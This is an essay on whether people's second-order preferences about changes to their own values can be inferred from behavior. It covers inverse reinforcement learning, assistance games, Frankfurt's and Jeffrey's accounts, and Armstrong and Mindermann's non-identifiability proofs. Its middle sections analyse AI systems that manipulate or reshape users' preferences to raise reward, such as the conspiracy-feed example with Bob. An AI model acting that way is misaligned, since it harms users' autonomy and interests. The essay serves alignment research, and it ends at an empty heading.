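# Can a person's preferences about changes to their own values be inferred from behavior?

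## Why an assistant would need to know which influences a person accepts

Many AI systems, from music recommenders to personal assistants, infer what a person wants largely from what that person does, and they can also change what the person wants. A service that has learned someone's taste in music chooses the next songs they hear, and those songs shape their taste. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, write that preferences lead to behavior, but that behavior often comes first and produces new preferences.

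People have views about changes to their own values. Someone might be glad that a friend argued them out of a prejudice, and angry to discover that an advertiser had influenced them without their noticing. A preference about one's own preferences is called a second-order preference, or a "meta-preference" in much of the AI literature. It can concern either which preferences to have or how they change. An assistant designed not to change people in ways they would object to seems to need to know these second-order preferences. Few people spell them out, so the assistant would have to infer them, mostly from behavior. Whether it could depends first on how machines infer ordinary preferences.

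### Inferring values from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation to show how much it is worth. A computer then searches for the policy that earns the most reward. A policy describes what a person or machine would do in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. That function then serves as a statement of what the person values.

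In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main problem with inferring preferences from behavior, which is that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a function that assigns zero reward to everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the person does. Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb that favors the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The rule yields a single answer, but the behavior doesn't show whether that answer is right.

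A reward function is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not achieve this, so watching a person for longer does not help. However, they show that in a model where people's choices are partly random, observing someone act on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, is enough to determine that function up to a constant. This result does not apply if moving to a new environment changes what the person values, because the observations then no longer describe a single reward function.

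Any such inference also needs an assumption about how values lead to behavior. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume that people choose optimally apart from some noise. The best-known version, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the expected value of the choice to the person and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never err. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people make systematic errors, which random noise can't reproduce.

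In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. A machine that assumed the move was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose. If the machine allows for random errors, it can discount one blunder, but a mistake that the player makes in every game will still look like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that behavior alone is not enough to separate a person's values from their irrationality.

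### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only observes the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it a participant, in a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a randomly drawn parameter θ, which determines the person's reward function. The person knows θ, but the machine begins with only a probability for each value θ might have. At every step, both players see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The world then moves to a new state, and the machine updates its probabilities based on what the person did.

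Since the machine's payoff is the person's reward, both gain when the person teaches the machine θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that observes two paperclips may well infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. Making one of each signals near indifference, so the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up a little now to be understood, and a machine that accounts for this can interpret actions as messages. Russell also counts explicit requests and commands among these actions.

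Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a set of "static reward parameters", so only the state of the world changes during play. This assumption reduces the machine's ignorance about the person to uncertainty over one hidden quantity, and it gives a single standard for judging the machine's help. It also looks safe, because a machine cannot gain by changing θ if no action in its model of the world changes it. Later work has mostly kept the assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero* (2025), moved from games with around ten possible settings of the reward parameters to one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, but still drew the setting once, at the start.

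### When the machine can change the person

Outside the model, an assistant's actions do affect the person's values. Russell lists this among the unsolved problems of his own approach, because a machine might "gradually mold" someone's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. It is also unclear whether the machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of the machine's actions. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He initially scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10 per step. But exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each further showing at 100. Over three steps, exposure brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while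 leaving him alone brings 30. A machine that maximizes the total of Bob's scores, each judged by his values at that step, will therefore convert him, even though he would have refused at the outset.

Carroll and colleagues use Bob, a toy example, to prove that such failures can occur, but they don't estimate how often. They also argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time optimize something close to this sum. Russell similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms selecting content for clicks will learn to make people's clicks more predictable. He supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote, so the claim is better read as a prediction from the incentives than as a measured effect.

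A machine that assumes a person's values are fixed also cannot detect when it has changed them. If it assumes Bob's θ never changes, it must interpret his new enthusiasm as evidence of what he wanted all along.

Recent theory only partly relaxes the assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preferences differ from round to round and give efficient learning methods with guaranteed performance. Their guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that some such restriction is necessary. In one simple game, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals to convey them, and the assistant scores when it guesses right. The best fixed pair of policies, chosen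 with hindsight, would score in at least two-thirds of the rounds, but an adversary who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold any pair of learners to about half. This is a worst case, since people's preferences are not chosen to defeat their assistants, but it means the existing guarantees do not carry over to an assistant that shapes the person it serves.

One reply is to build the change into a fixed, conditional reward function, in which Bob values quiet evenings unless he has seen conspiracy theories, in which case he values those. This works formally, and Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score whole histories, including the changes in the person, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a single reward function. But the difficulty was deciding how to score the histories. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide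 a multitude of sins*, a post in an online debate about assistance games, uses heroin as an example. People who are forced to take heroin tend to want more of it. A machine with this information has to use a reward function consistent with it, and some of the consistent conditional functions count giving the first dose as helping the person.

### Whether a dislike of manipulation would restrain the machine

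One appealing view is that nobody has to write a rule against manipulation for a machine that maximizes a person's reward. If Bob hates manipulation, then on this view his hatred is part of his reward function, so manipulating him lowers his reward, and the machine will leave his values alone.

One participant defended this idea in the discussion of another post from the same debate, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game). The participant argued that a machine reasoning properly from a probabilistic model would not manipulate people to change what it learns from them. It would do so only if its designers specified the updating rule directly or built a model in which the machine's actions affect the user's preferences, and the participant saw no reason why designers would do either. That is a fair point if the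 user's values are fixed. But if the machine does affect the user's values, a model that makes preferences depend on its actions is the accurate one. The machine is then kept from manipulating the user only by a false model of its own effects, and it can still change the user's values by accident.

Suppose instead that the machine's picture is accurate. The person's dislike can then restrain it only if it can learn of that dislike. As an illustration, suppose an assistant could reshape someone's tastes, and that doing so has a value of 1 if the person accepts it and −5 if the person objects. If *q* is the probability that the person objects, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 1 − 6*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below one-sixth. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should raise *q* only when it sees behavior that is more likely from a person who objects than from one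 who accepts. Someone who does not notice the reshaping behaves the same way in either case, so *q* stays where the designers set it. The assistant goes ahead if they set it at 10 percent and holds back if they set it at 20 percent, whatever the person's actual view.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, also from that debate, states the condition in words: the person has to be aware that manipulation is possible and have enough room to communicate what they think of it. A person who notices an influence may complain, change a setting or cancel a subscription, and the assistance game is well suited to treating such acts as messages. But people can't respond this way to influence they don't notice, and an influence that works well enough can remove their objection before they voice it, as happened to Bob.

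### Mara's year of short videos

In an invented case, Mara watches short videos every evening on a service that recommends them. She says she would rather read. The service has a setting that lets it develop her tastes, and she leaves it on. After a year she likes short videos more than she did. What can the service conclude about whether she accepts the change?

The assistant has more evidence from Mara's evenings than from any other source. A system built on inverse reinforcement learning would infer from them that she values the videos, but they might equally reflect a habit she regrets. Her remark about reading suggests that she may not value the videos, but Franklin and colleagues report that recommender systems have widely dropped what users say in favor of what they do, because statements predict behavior less well. Predicting what Mara will watch is a different task from finding out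 what she approves of, so success at prediction does not settle which evidence the assistant should trust. Her remark is also ambiguous. It may express a wish to be someone who enjoys reading, or it may only be the sort of thing people say.

The setting seems most relevant, since it concerns change in her tastes. But she may have left it on because she never read it, or because she read it and expected better documentaries. Her greater liking at the end of the year is no more reliable a sign of approval, because the service helped produce it.

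Mara's endorsement, meaning her approval of a preference she has or of an influence on her preferences, also depends on when she is asked and what she knows at the time. In January, she might not mind the recommendations if she knew nothing about how they work, but refuse them if she were shown the likely result. In December, she might be content with the change, but less so after seeing how the service had brought it about. Two women could have exactly this record, one pleased with how the year went and the other dismayed, and the service could not tell them apart.

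The question of what the service may conclude combines three questions. The first is whether Mara has a settled second-order preference about the change at all. She may never have thought about how her tastes develop, or her view may shift with her mood and with how the question is worded. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one "true reward function" across all their states of mind, and a view about influence could be just as unsettled.

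If she does have such a preference, it is still unclear whether data could identify it, and under which assumptions. The record described above could not, since it fits both women. Other evidence might do better, such as her answers to careful questions or her choices about what the service may show her next year. The formal models are of limited use so far. Carroll and colleagues concede that theirs can represent a preference about influence only indirectly, through whether the influence is optimal under the person's reward function.

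Even if the service knew exactly what Mara thought in January and in December, it would still have to choose which of the two views to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired, is scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The numbers in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed. Knowing how strongly a person feels before and after a change is therefore not enough to decide which preference to follow.

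## Kinds of preference about one's own preferences

Much of the modern discussion of second-order preferences goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt observed that people want things and also want to have or lack particular wants. One of his examples is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. He wants to crave the drug without wanting to take it, and he may arrange matters so that he can't take it if the craving comes. An observer who saw him lock the drug cabinet could easily conclude that he didn't want the craving either.

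The physician may have no desire for the drug at all, but a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act must already have that desire. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move one to act a "second-order volition". He illustrates it with three addicts who have the same physical dependence and all take the drug. The unwilling addict also wants to refrain and wants that desire to prevail, but he loses the struggle every time. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel torn between taking the drug and refraining, but he doesn't care which desire prevails.

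A record of when each man took the drug would not distinguish them, but their struggles or what each would do if the craving weakened might. The wanton also shows that a person may have no second-order volition to infer. Frankfurt thought that ordinary adults act wantonly some of the time, and that a person whose second-order desires conflict badly enough may end up without a second-order volition.

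Frankfurt wrote about desires, which can have a single object. A preference compares two things, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey took up preferences in "Preference among Preferences", an article in The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. As Moutafakis (1987) explains in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences. A statement of preference is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref". Let S mean that a person smokes and N that the person does not. A smoker who would rather be someone who preferred not smoking then has two preferences:

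- S Pref N
- (N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N)

The two lines are consistent. Holding both S Pref N and N Pref S would be contradictory, but the lower line ranks those two preferences and doesn't change how the upper line ranks smoking itself. The notation also allows higher levels. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, describes a smoker who prefers his wish to prefer not smoking over his preference for smoking. This is a third-order preference, and Stanovich doubts that most people go much higher. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) uses such rankings in a formal model of changing one's mind. In the model, a ranking of a person's own comparisons guides which of them to revise when they conflict with something new, such as a moral rule.

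### Approval, wishes about the future, and the means of change

Unlike Frankfurt and Jeffrey, Ashton and Franklin (2022) were thinking about a machine that changes people. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they distinguish three notions that "second-order preference" can cover.

The simplest kind is approval or disapproval of a preference one has now. Ashton and Franklin set this out in a two-by-two table. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has a "righteous" one. A person may also hate exercise and be ashamed of hating it, or hate something and be pleased to hate it.

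A person can also have a wish about what they will prefer later, which Ashton and Franklin call a conative preference. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. Finally, people have preferences about what causes their preferences to change, called preference-change preferences. Most people are happy to change through learning and experience they sought out themselves, and most object when someone else changes their preferences without permission.

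These notions often go together, but none of them implies another. Ashton and Franklin point out that having a guilty pleasure does not mean wanting to be rid of it. A man may be embarrassed by his love of reality television and still be sorry to lose it. Conversely, a young lawyer might be glad of her competitiveness, which serves her well, but hope to lose it by the time she has children. The economics paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* similarly distinguishes a person torn among several preferences at once from a person whose single preference changes over time, and who may or may not identify with the change.

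A person can judge the process that changes a preference differently from the result. The author who wishes he liked mushrooms might welcome a year of good cooking that gave him the taste, but be furious to learn that a food company had done it with images too brief for him to notice, even though he now had the taste he wanted. According to one explanation cited by Franklin and colleagues, such methods are wrong because they leave a person unable to understand correctly why they have the preference. By contrast, someone who believes in open debate may lose an argument and come away with an opinion she had hoped never to hold. She dislikes the result but has no complaint about the process.

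An assistant that learned only one of these things could therefore do harm. If it learned that the reality television was a guilty pleasure and began to wean the man off it, it would be acting against his wish to keep it. Leaving everyone's tastes alone can also do harm. Ashton and Franklin count it as a bad outcome when a recommender prevents someone from developing in a way they want to, because this can trap them in preferences they would like to leave behind. They criticize several technical safeguards against manipulation for the same reason.

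People who disapprove of one of their preferences may also object mainly to its effects. A discussion under the forum post *Wanting to Want* concerns Mimi, a heroin user who is upset that she wants heroin. One commenter imagines a "Heroin 2.0" that doesn't ruin her health or reduce her ambition, and guesses that Mimi would be much less upset about wanting it. If so, she objects mostly to what the desire does to her life, and ordinary preferences for health and achievement would explain her objection. Other cases are harder to explain this way. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't. Many of them would presumably still wish this even if they could be sure that the instincts would never affect their actions.

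Mara, who spent a year watching recommended videos while saying she would rather read, could hold almost any combination of these attitudes. She may be ashamed of liking short videos or happy to like them. She may hope to like them less next year, or hope that nothing changes. She may accept a service that develops her tastes by showing her things and noting what she skips, but not one that learns when she is tired and chooses those moments. If the answer to each of these three questions is yes or no, there are eight combinations, or 27 if she can also be indifferent. Her record is compatible with all of them. If, like Mimi, she objects mainly to the consequences, her remark about reading may express only annoyance at the lost hours. A service that showed her ten good minutes a night would then meet her complaint without changing her tastes.

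### Approval before, during and after a change

Any of these attitudes can itself change, and Frankfurt's willing addict shows why the timing of a person's approval matters. Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug of his own free will because he wants his desire for it to move him to act. In a footnote, he adds that if someone else deliberately made the man an addict, they may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. This leaves open whether the other person was entitled to make him an addict. Watson, in his introduction to the volume, asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might also have second-order volitions that they succeed in acting on. He thinks brainwashing needs a different treatment from compulsion because it can produce the approval along with the desire.

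Suppose that in March the addict has never touched the drug and would refuse it. In April an acquaintance begins slipping it into his drinks, and he soon finds out but keeps taking it. By June he is a willing addict and says he would not want things any other way.

If approval has to come before the change, the acquaintance wronged him. An advantage of this standard is that the drug did not influence his March judgment. Ashton and Franklin suggest something like it for recommender systems. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask them first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. But they also point out that the system could first change the person's second-order preferences and then ask. To rule this out, the system would have to ask before it had any influence on the person, and it is too late for that if they have used the service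 every evening for years. Requiring prior approval also rules out some changes that people are later grateful for. Diana, who did not want to be nudged off the couch but was later glad of it, would have refused her trainer just as the addict would have refused his acquaintance.

Approval during the change has a different weakness. In late April, the man knows more about the drug than he did in March and can still stop, so his carrying on is some evidence that he accepts the change. But his values have already begun to change. He may agree to each dose because it takes him only slightly further than he has already gone, yet never agree to the whole course from March to June. In that case, inferring approval of the whole course from his approval of each dose would give the wrong answer to the question he would have cared about most.

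In June the man approves of the change. If later approval were enough, any influence strong enough to make people grateful for it would be acceptable. But ignoring later approval altogether would mean ignoring Diana's, along with that of most adults who resisted their schooling as children. It might help to ask whether the approval outlasts the influence. If the man is horrified once the drug has left his body, his approval in June looks like another effect of the drug. If Diana still values exercise a year after she stops using the trainer, her approval looks more like her own. This test would still not detect thorough brainwashing, which is meant to last.

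The remaining option is to ask what he would approve of if he knew everything relevant. But it is not obvious whether to ask him as he was in March or as he was in June, because even with all the same facts, he might refuse the change in March and be content with it in June. Some of the relevant information is also hard to supply without changing the person who receives it. Frankfurt's physician thought that he could understand the craving only by having it, but if the man acquired the craving in order to judge the addict fairly, he would no longer be the man he was in March. Steiner's talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives a milder example, in which reading a textbook may make someone more capable and also shift what they want to become, in ways that have little to do with what the book taught.

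Franklin and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Theories of what is truly in a person's interest usually appeal to the preferences the person would have after calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. But wanting to be guided by one's calm, reflective self is already a second-order preference, and not everyone has it. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. So what a person would approve of under hypothetical conditions can't replace their actual second-order preferences, because we need some of those preferences to decide which conditions count.

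The physician's case shows that prior approval has limits even when a person gives it freely. He agreed to acquire a craving but locked the cabinet. If the plan works, he may later want the cabinet open. Someone who unlocked it because he had agreed to the craving would misread his consent, which covered having the desire but excluded satisfying it.

The only act in Mara's record that might count as approval in advance is that she left the setting on. Nothing in the record shows whether she reconsidered during the year. It takes experiments to measure how much people's approval changes with the timing and wording of the question.

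### Whether the smoker has one second-order preference

Even at a single moment, it is unclear what counts as having a second-order preference. Steiner offers three things it could mean for a smoker to want to quit. If offered a pill that would stop them from smoking, the smoker might take it. They might feel and talk like a person who wants to quit. Or, if they were helping to train a very powerful AI, they might try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among their real preferences.

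A smoker who does one of these things would often do the others, but not necessarily. Someone might take the pill to lower an insurance premium without being ashamed of liking cigarettes. Another smoker might sincerely say they want to quit but refuse the pill because they want to stop by their own effort. That smoker has a preference about the process, and an assistant would be mistaken to treat the refusal as proof that they are content as they are.

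What people say about their preferences can also mislead. A commenter on *You’re allowed to say “X is the action I would want to take, but I wouldn’t be able to”* argues that smokers are judged less harshly if they present themselves as helpless addicts than if they say they like smoking. This is one person's observation, and the commenter admits it is controversial, but it gives a plausible reason why a smoker might talk about quitting without much wanting to.

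The change to the AI's code concerns which preferences an assistant should act on, rather than which preferences the smoker approves of having, hopes to have, or would accept a given way of acquiring. A smoker might change the code and refuse the pill because they are content to go on smoking but don't want a machine to treat the habit as a goal and keep the house stocked with cigarettes. A smoker who hates the habit might leave the code alone because they would rather have cigarettes at hand than go through withdrawal this month. For designing an assistant, preferences about what it should act on may be the most useful of the four kinds to know.

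Steiner thinks the pill, the talk and the code belong together because they tend to occur together, not because all three express some further thing in the smoker. Preferences, he says, "aren't really written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". He sees them as a pattern that people use to predict and describe one another and themselves, and second-order preferences as one part of that pattern.

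The opposing view is that the smoker either wants to be rid of the desire to smoke or does not, and that the three responses are better or worse evidence of which is true. Frankfurt's essay supports this view, because he allows that people may be unaware of what they want, deceive themselves about it or be mistaken, and he extends this to second-order desires. If people can be wrong about their second-order desires, it is natural to think that there are facts about those desires.

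Steiner's view also allows for mistakes, which weakens that argument. A smoker who says they are desperate to quit but turns down every pill, patch and clinic has misdescribed themselves, as anyone who knows the rest of their behavior can see. The view that there is a fact to find also faces an objection from economics. Some economists try to recover people's true preferences by removing the mistakes from their choices, which is called preference purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023) discusses critics who say that this assumes an implausible "inner rational agent" with orderly preferences hidden under the errors. A defender of the view could avoid the objection by allowing second-order preferences to be disorderly, but the more disorderly they are, the less they differ from Steiner's pattern.

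Another approach is to define the term through choices. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, models an evaluator who values a choice partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that the chooser preferred that outcome to every alternative. The paper opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, and she replies that he should want to. The dishes would be equally clean either way, but once she has asked, not washing them means refusing her, so washing them reveals much less about what he wants. An earlier version, *Preference over preferences*, applies the idea to people's views of their own preferences, such as a wish to be someone who would rather exercise than overeat. Defining the term this way makes it exact and ties it to what an observer could in principle see. But the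 definition itself decides which choices count, so it can't show that the pill, the talk and the code were signs of the same thing.

Both sides can accept that there is a fact about whether the smoker would take the pill if offered it today. They disagree about whether any further fact makes one response the true expression of what the smoker wants. This matters for an assistant when the responses conflict. If there is a further fact, at least one response is misleading, and better evidence might show which. Otherwise, the assistant could know everything about the smoker and still have to choose which response to respect. Even finding such a fact would not settle which response should take priority. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak second-order preference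 should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

Sometimes the service doesn't have to decide whether two wishes express a single preference. Mara might gladly tell it to stop treating what she does in the evenings as a guide to what she values, but refuse a feature that would dull her interest in videos. The service could respect both wishes. It would have to decide if she turned the feature on every Sunday morning and off again every Sunday night.

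## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from irrationality

Mara may spend her evenings watching videos because she values it or because it is a habit she regrets. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a machine could not tell such explanations apart even if it knew everything a person would ever do. They also argued, less conclusively, that favoring simple explanations would not help. This second claim is more surprising, because scientists usually rely on simplicity when several theories fit the same data.

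### Any reward function fits any behavior

In their model, a person moves between situations, called states, and takes an action in each. The reward function R returns a number from −1 to 1, and the policy π gives one action for each state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) is how the person would behave if R described her values. The planner includes her skill, ignorance, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π. Each compatible pair decomposes her behavior into values and a way of pursuing them.

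Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. A person's behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The problem extends well beyond one unrealistic planner. Suppose Mara is either tired or rested in the evening, and either watches or reads. She watches when tired and reads when rested, which is one of four possible policies. If each combination of state and activity has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ possible planners. For any reward function, including one on which Mara hates reading, exactly a quarter of the planners produce her actual policy. If a machine starts by treating all planners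 as equally likely, whatever her values, her behavior is equally probable under all 81 reward functions. By Bayes' rule, the machine would then learn nothing from her behavior about which reward function is hers.

To learn anything about a person's values from her behavior, a machine must start by assigning some planners, or ways of turning values into actions, a higher probability than others. If the planner doesn't depend on her values, the probability of her policy π given a reward function R is the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) · P(p). Computing this sum requires P(p), which is an assumption about how people turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

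More observation can't separate Mara's values from her irrationality, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows her whole policy and how the world works. The machine can predict what she would do in every situation, including ones that will never arise and ones in which somebody manipulates or coerces her. The paper later uses these last cases to model manipulation. Her answers to questions are behavior too, so the policy already includes her remark that she would rather read. Depending on the planner, she says this either because it is true or because it sounds good.

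This ambiguity is easy to underrate because others are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing that matters. A more serious problem remains even when the planner is known, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Give every state s an arbitrary number h(s), and replace each reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s), where s′ is the next state and β measures patience. The person now gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so her best course of action stays the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two reward functions can still lead to different behavior once the environment changes. Cao and colleagues could therefore recover rewards by observing someone in several environments, but their method depends on knowing the planner. If the planner is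 unknown, every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the person's behavior in every environment.

### How badly an assistant could go wrong

Suppose an assistant has to act for Mara without knowing her reward function. Its regret is the reward it fails to obtain for her. If V(σ, R) is the expected total reward when the assistant follows policy σ, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy could earn, then

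Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. The assistant can't rule out that reward function.

This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about machines that see a distorted version of their true reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1 over t steps, and the proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant's policy earns a total of G under R, its regret is M − G. Under the mirror image, the policy earns t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G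 − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

With M = 9 and m = 1, an assistant that aims for the middle and earns 5 has a regret of 4 under either reward function. One that bets on R and earns 9 has no regret if it is right and a regret of 8 if it is wrong. The bound describes the worst case, not how likely that case is. The bound also wasn't new. A reviewer of an earlier draft thought that carrying the result over from Everitt and colleagues had taken little work, and urged that the paper put more weight on its argument about simplicity (NeurIPS review page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2018).

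### Three absurd explanations of Mara's evenings

That argument starts from three decompositions that fit any policy but hardly anyone would accept. The table applies them to Mara's two-state policy and adds a more sensible one for comparison.

| Decomposition | Rewards when tired | Rewards when rested | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | watch 0, read 0 | watch 0, read 0 | Watches when tired and reads when rested, whatever the rewards |
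| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | watch 1, read 0 | watch 0, read 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | watch −1, read 0 | watch 0, read −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| A reader with a weakness | watch 0, read 1 | watch 0, read 1 | Takes the better action when rested, but watches when tired |

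All four decompositions predict the same choices, but an assistant that tried to maximize the rewards would treat Mara very differently under each. Under the zero-reward decomposition, it could throw out her books at no loss. Under the greedy one, she never makes a mistake, so the assistant would keep the videos ready for tired evenings. Under the anti-greedy one, she gets everything wrong, so the assistant would try to make her read when she is tired and watch when she is rested. This agrees with the sensible decomposition about her tired evenings but would spoil her rested ones.

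Ordinary statistical practice allows a construction similar to the greedy decomposition. Rawat and Rust note that in the standard model of partly random choice, anyone can set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting model always fits her behavior perfectly, but its rewards generally differ from her actual ones.

### Why simplicity does not rule them out

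One could object that these decompositions look contrived and that Occam's razor should rule them out. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a decomposition's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A machine with a simplicity prior assigns a lower starting probability to decompositions that need longer programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

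On this measure, the three absurd decompositions are all close to the simplest possible. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, and this takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Going from the policy to each absurd pair also takes very little code. The indifferent planner is a function that ignores its input and returns the policy, and its reward is zero. The greedy planner's reward function gives 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Adding two minus signs to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one.

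How close depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if these conversions never add more than c bits to the length of a pair. In such a language, if the simplest pair compatible with the policy has a program of K bits, each of the three absurd pairs has a program of at most K + c bits.

The same reasoning applies to a pair that people would find sensible. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behavior whenever (p, R) does, and it is about as simple in a reasonable language. If Mara values books and sometimes fails to read them under one decomposition, then under the negated one she hates books and fails, just as systematically, to avoid them.

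### What is proved and what is conjecture

Even if the absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity, a machine with a simplicity prior might still choose the sensible pair by a wide margin if that pair were the simplest of all. If each extra bit halves the probability, a pair that is 20 bits more complex is about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture this but do not prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would largely solve the original problem.

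Their first argument for the conjecture is that a sensible decomposition has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full account of someone's values and mistakes has to specify how strong this effect is for that person, and why it appears stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore reflects facts about whoever made it, which the policy doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behavior without finding one.

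A critic can accept these points and still dispute the conclusion. The points suggest that a sensible decomposition is complex, but human behavior is complex too, and what matters is how much the two differ in complexity. Perhaps the shortest program for Mara's behavior represents what she values and then pursues it imperfectly. In that case, the program for the indifferent planner would contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, so it would be longer.

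The reply is that a sensible pair determines facts that the policy does not. For instance, it implies that paying more after seeing a high number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not. These facts make the program longer unless some short rule derives them all from behavior. The reply is plausible, but it rests on the long failure to find such a rule, which is weak evidence that none exists.

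The same NeurIPS reviewer first objected that the draft had not justified this assumption, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

The mirror image (−p, −R) is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A simplicity prior might favor one of the pair by a few bits, but only because of how many symbols a program needs for a minus sign. Physicists can ignore such differences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post defending the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could count against the angels, but this hardly matters because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of Mara's values can also make the same predictions about her behavior, but an assistant that acted on the wrong one would work against her.

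### Other languages and other measures of simplicity

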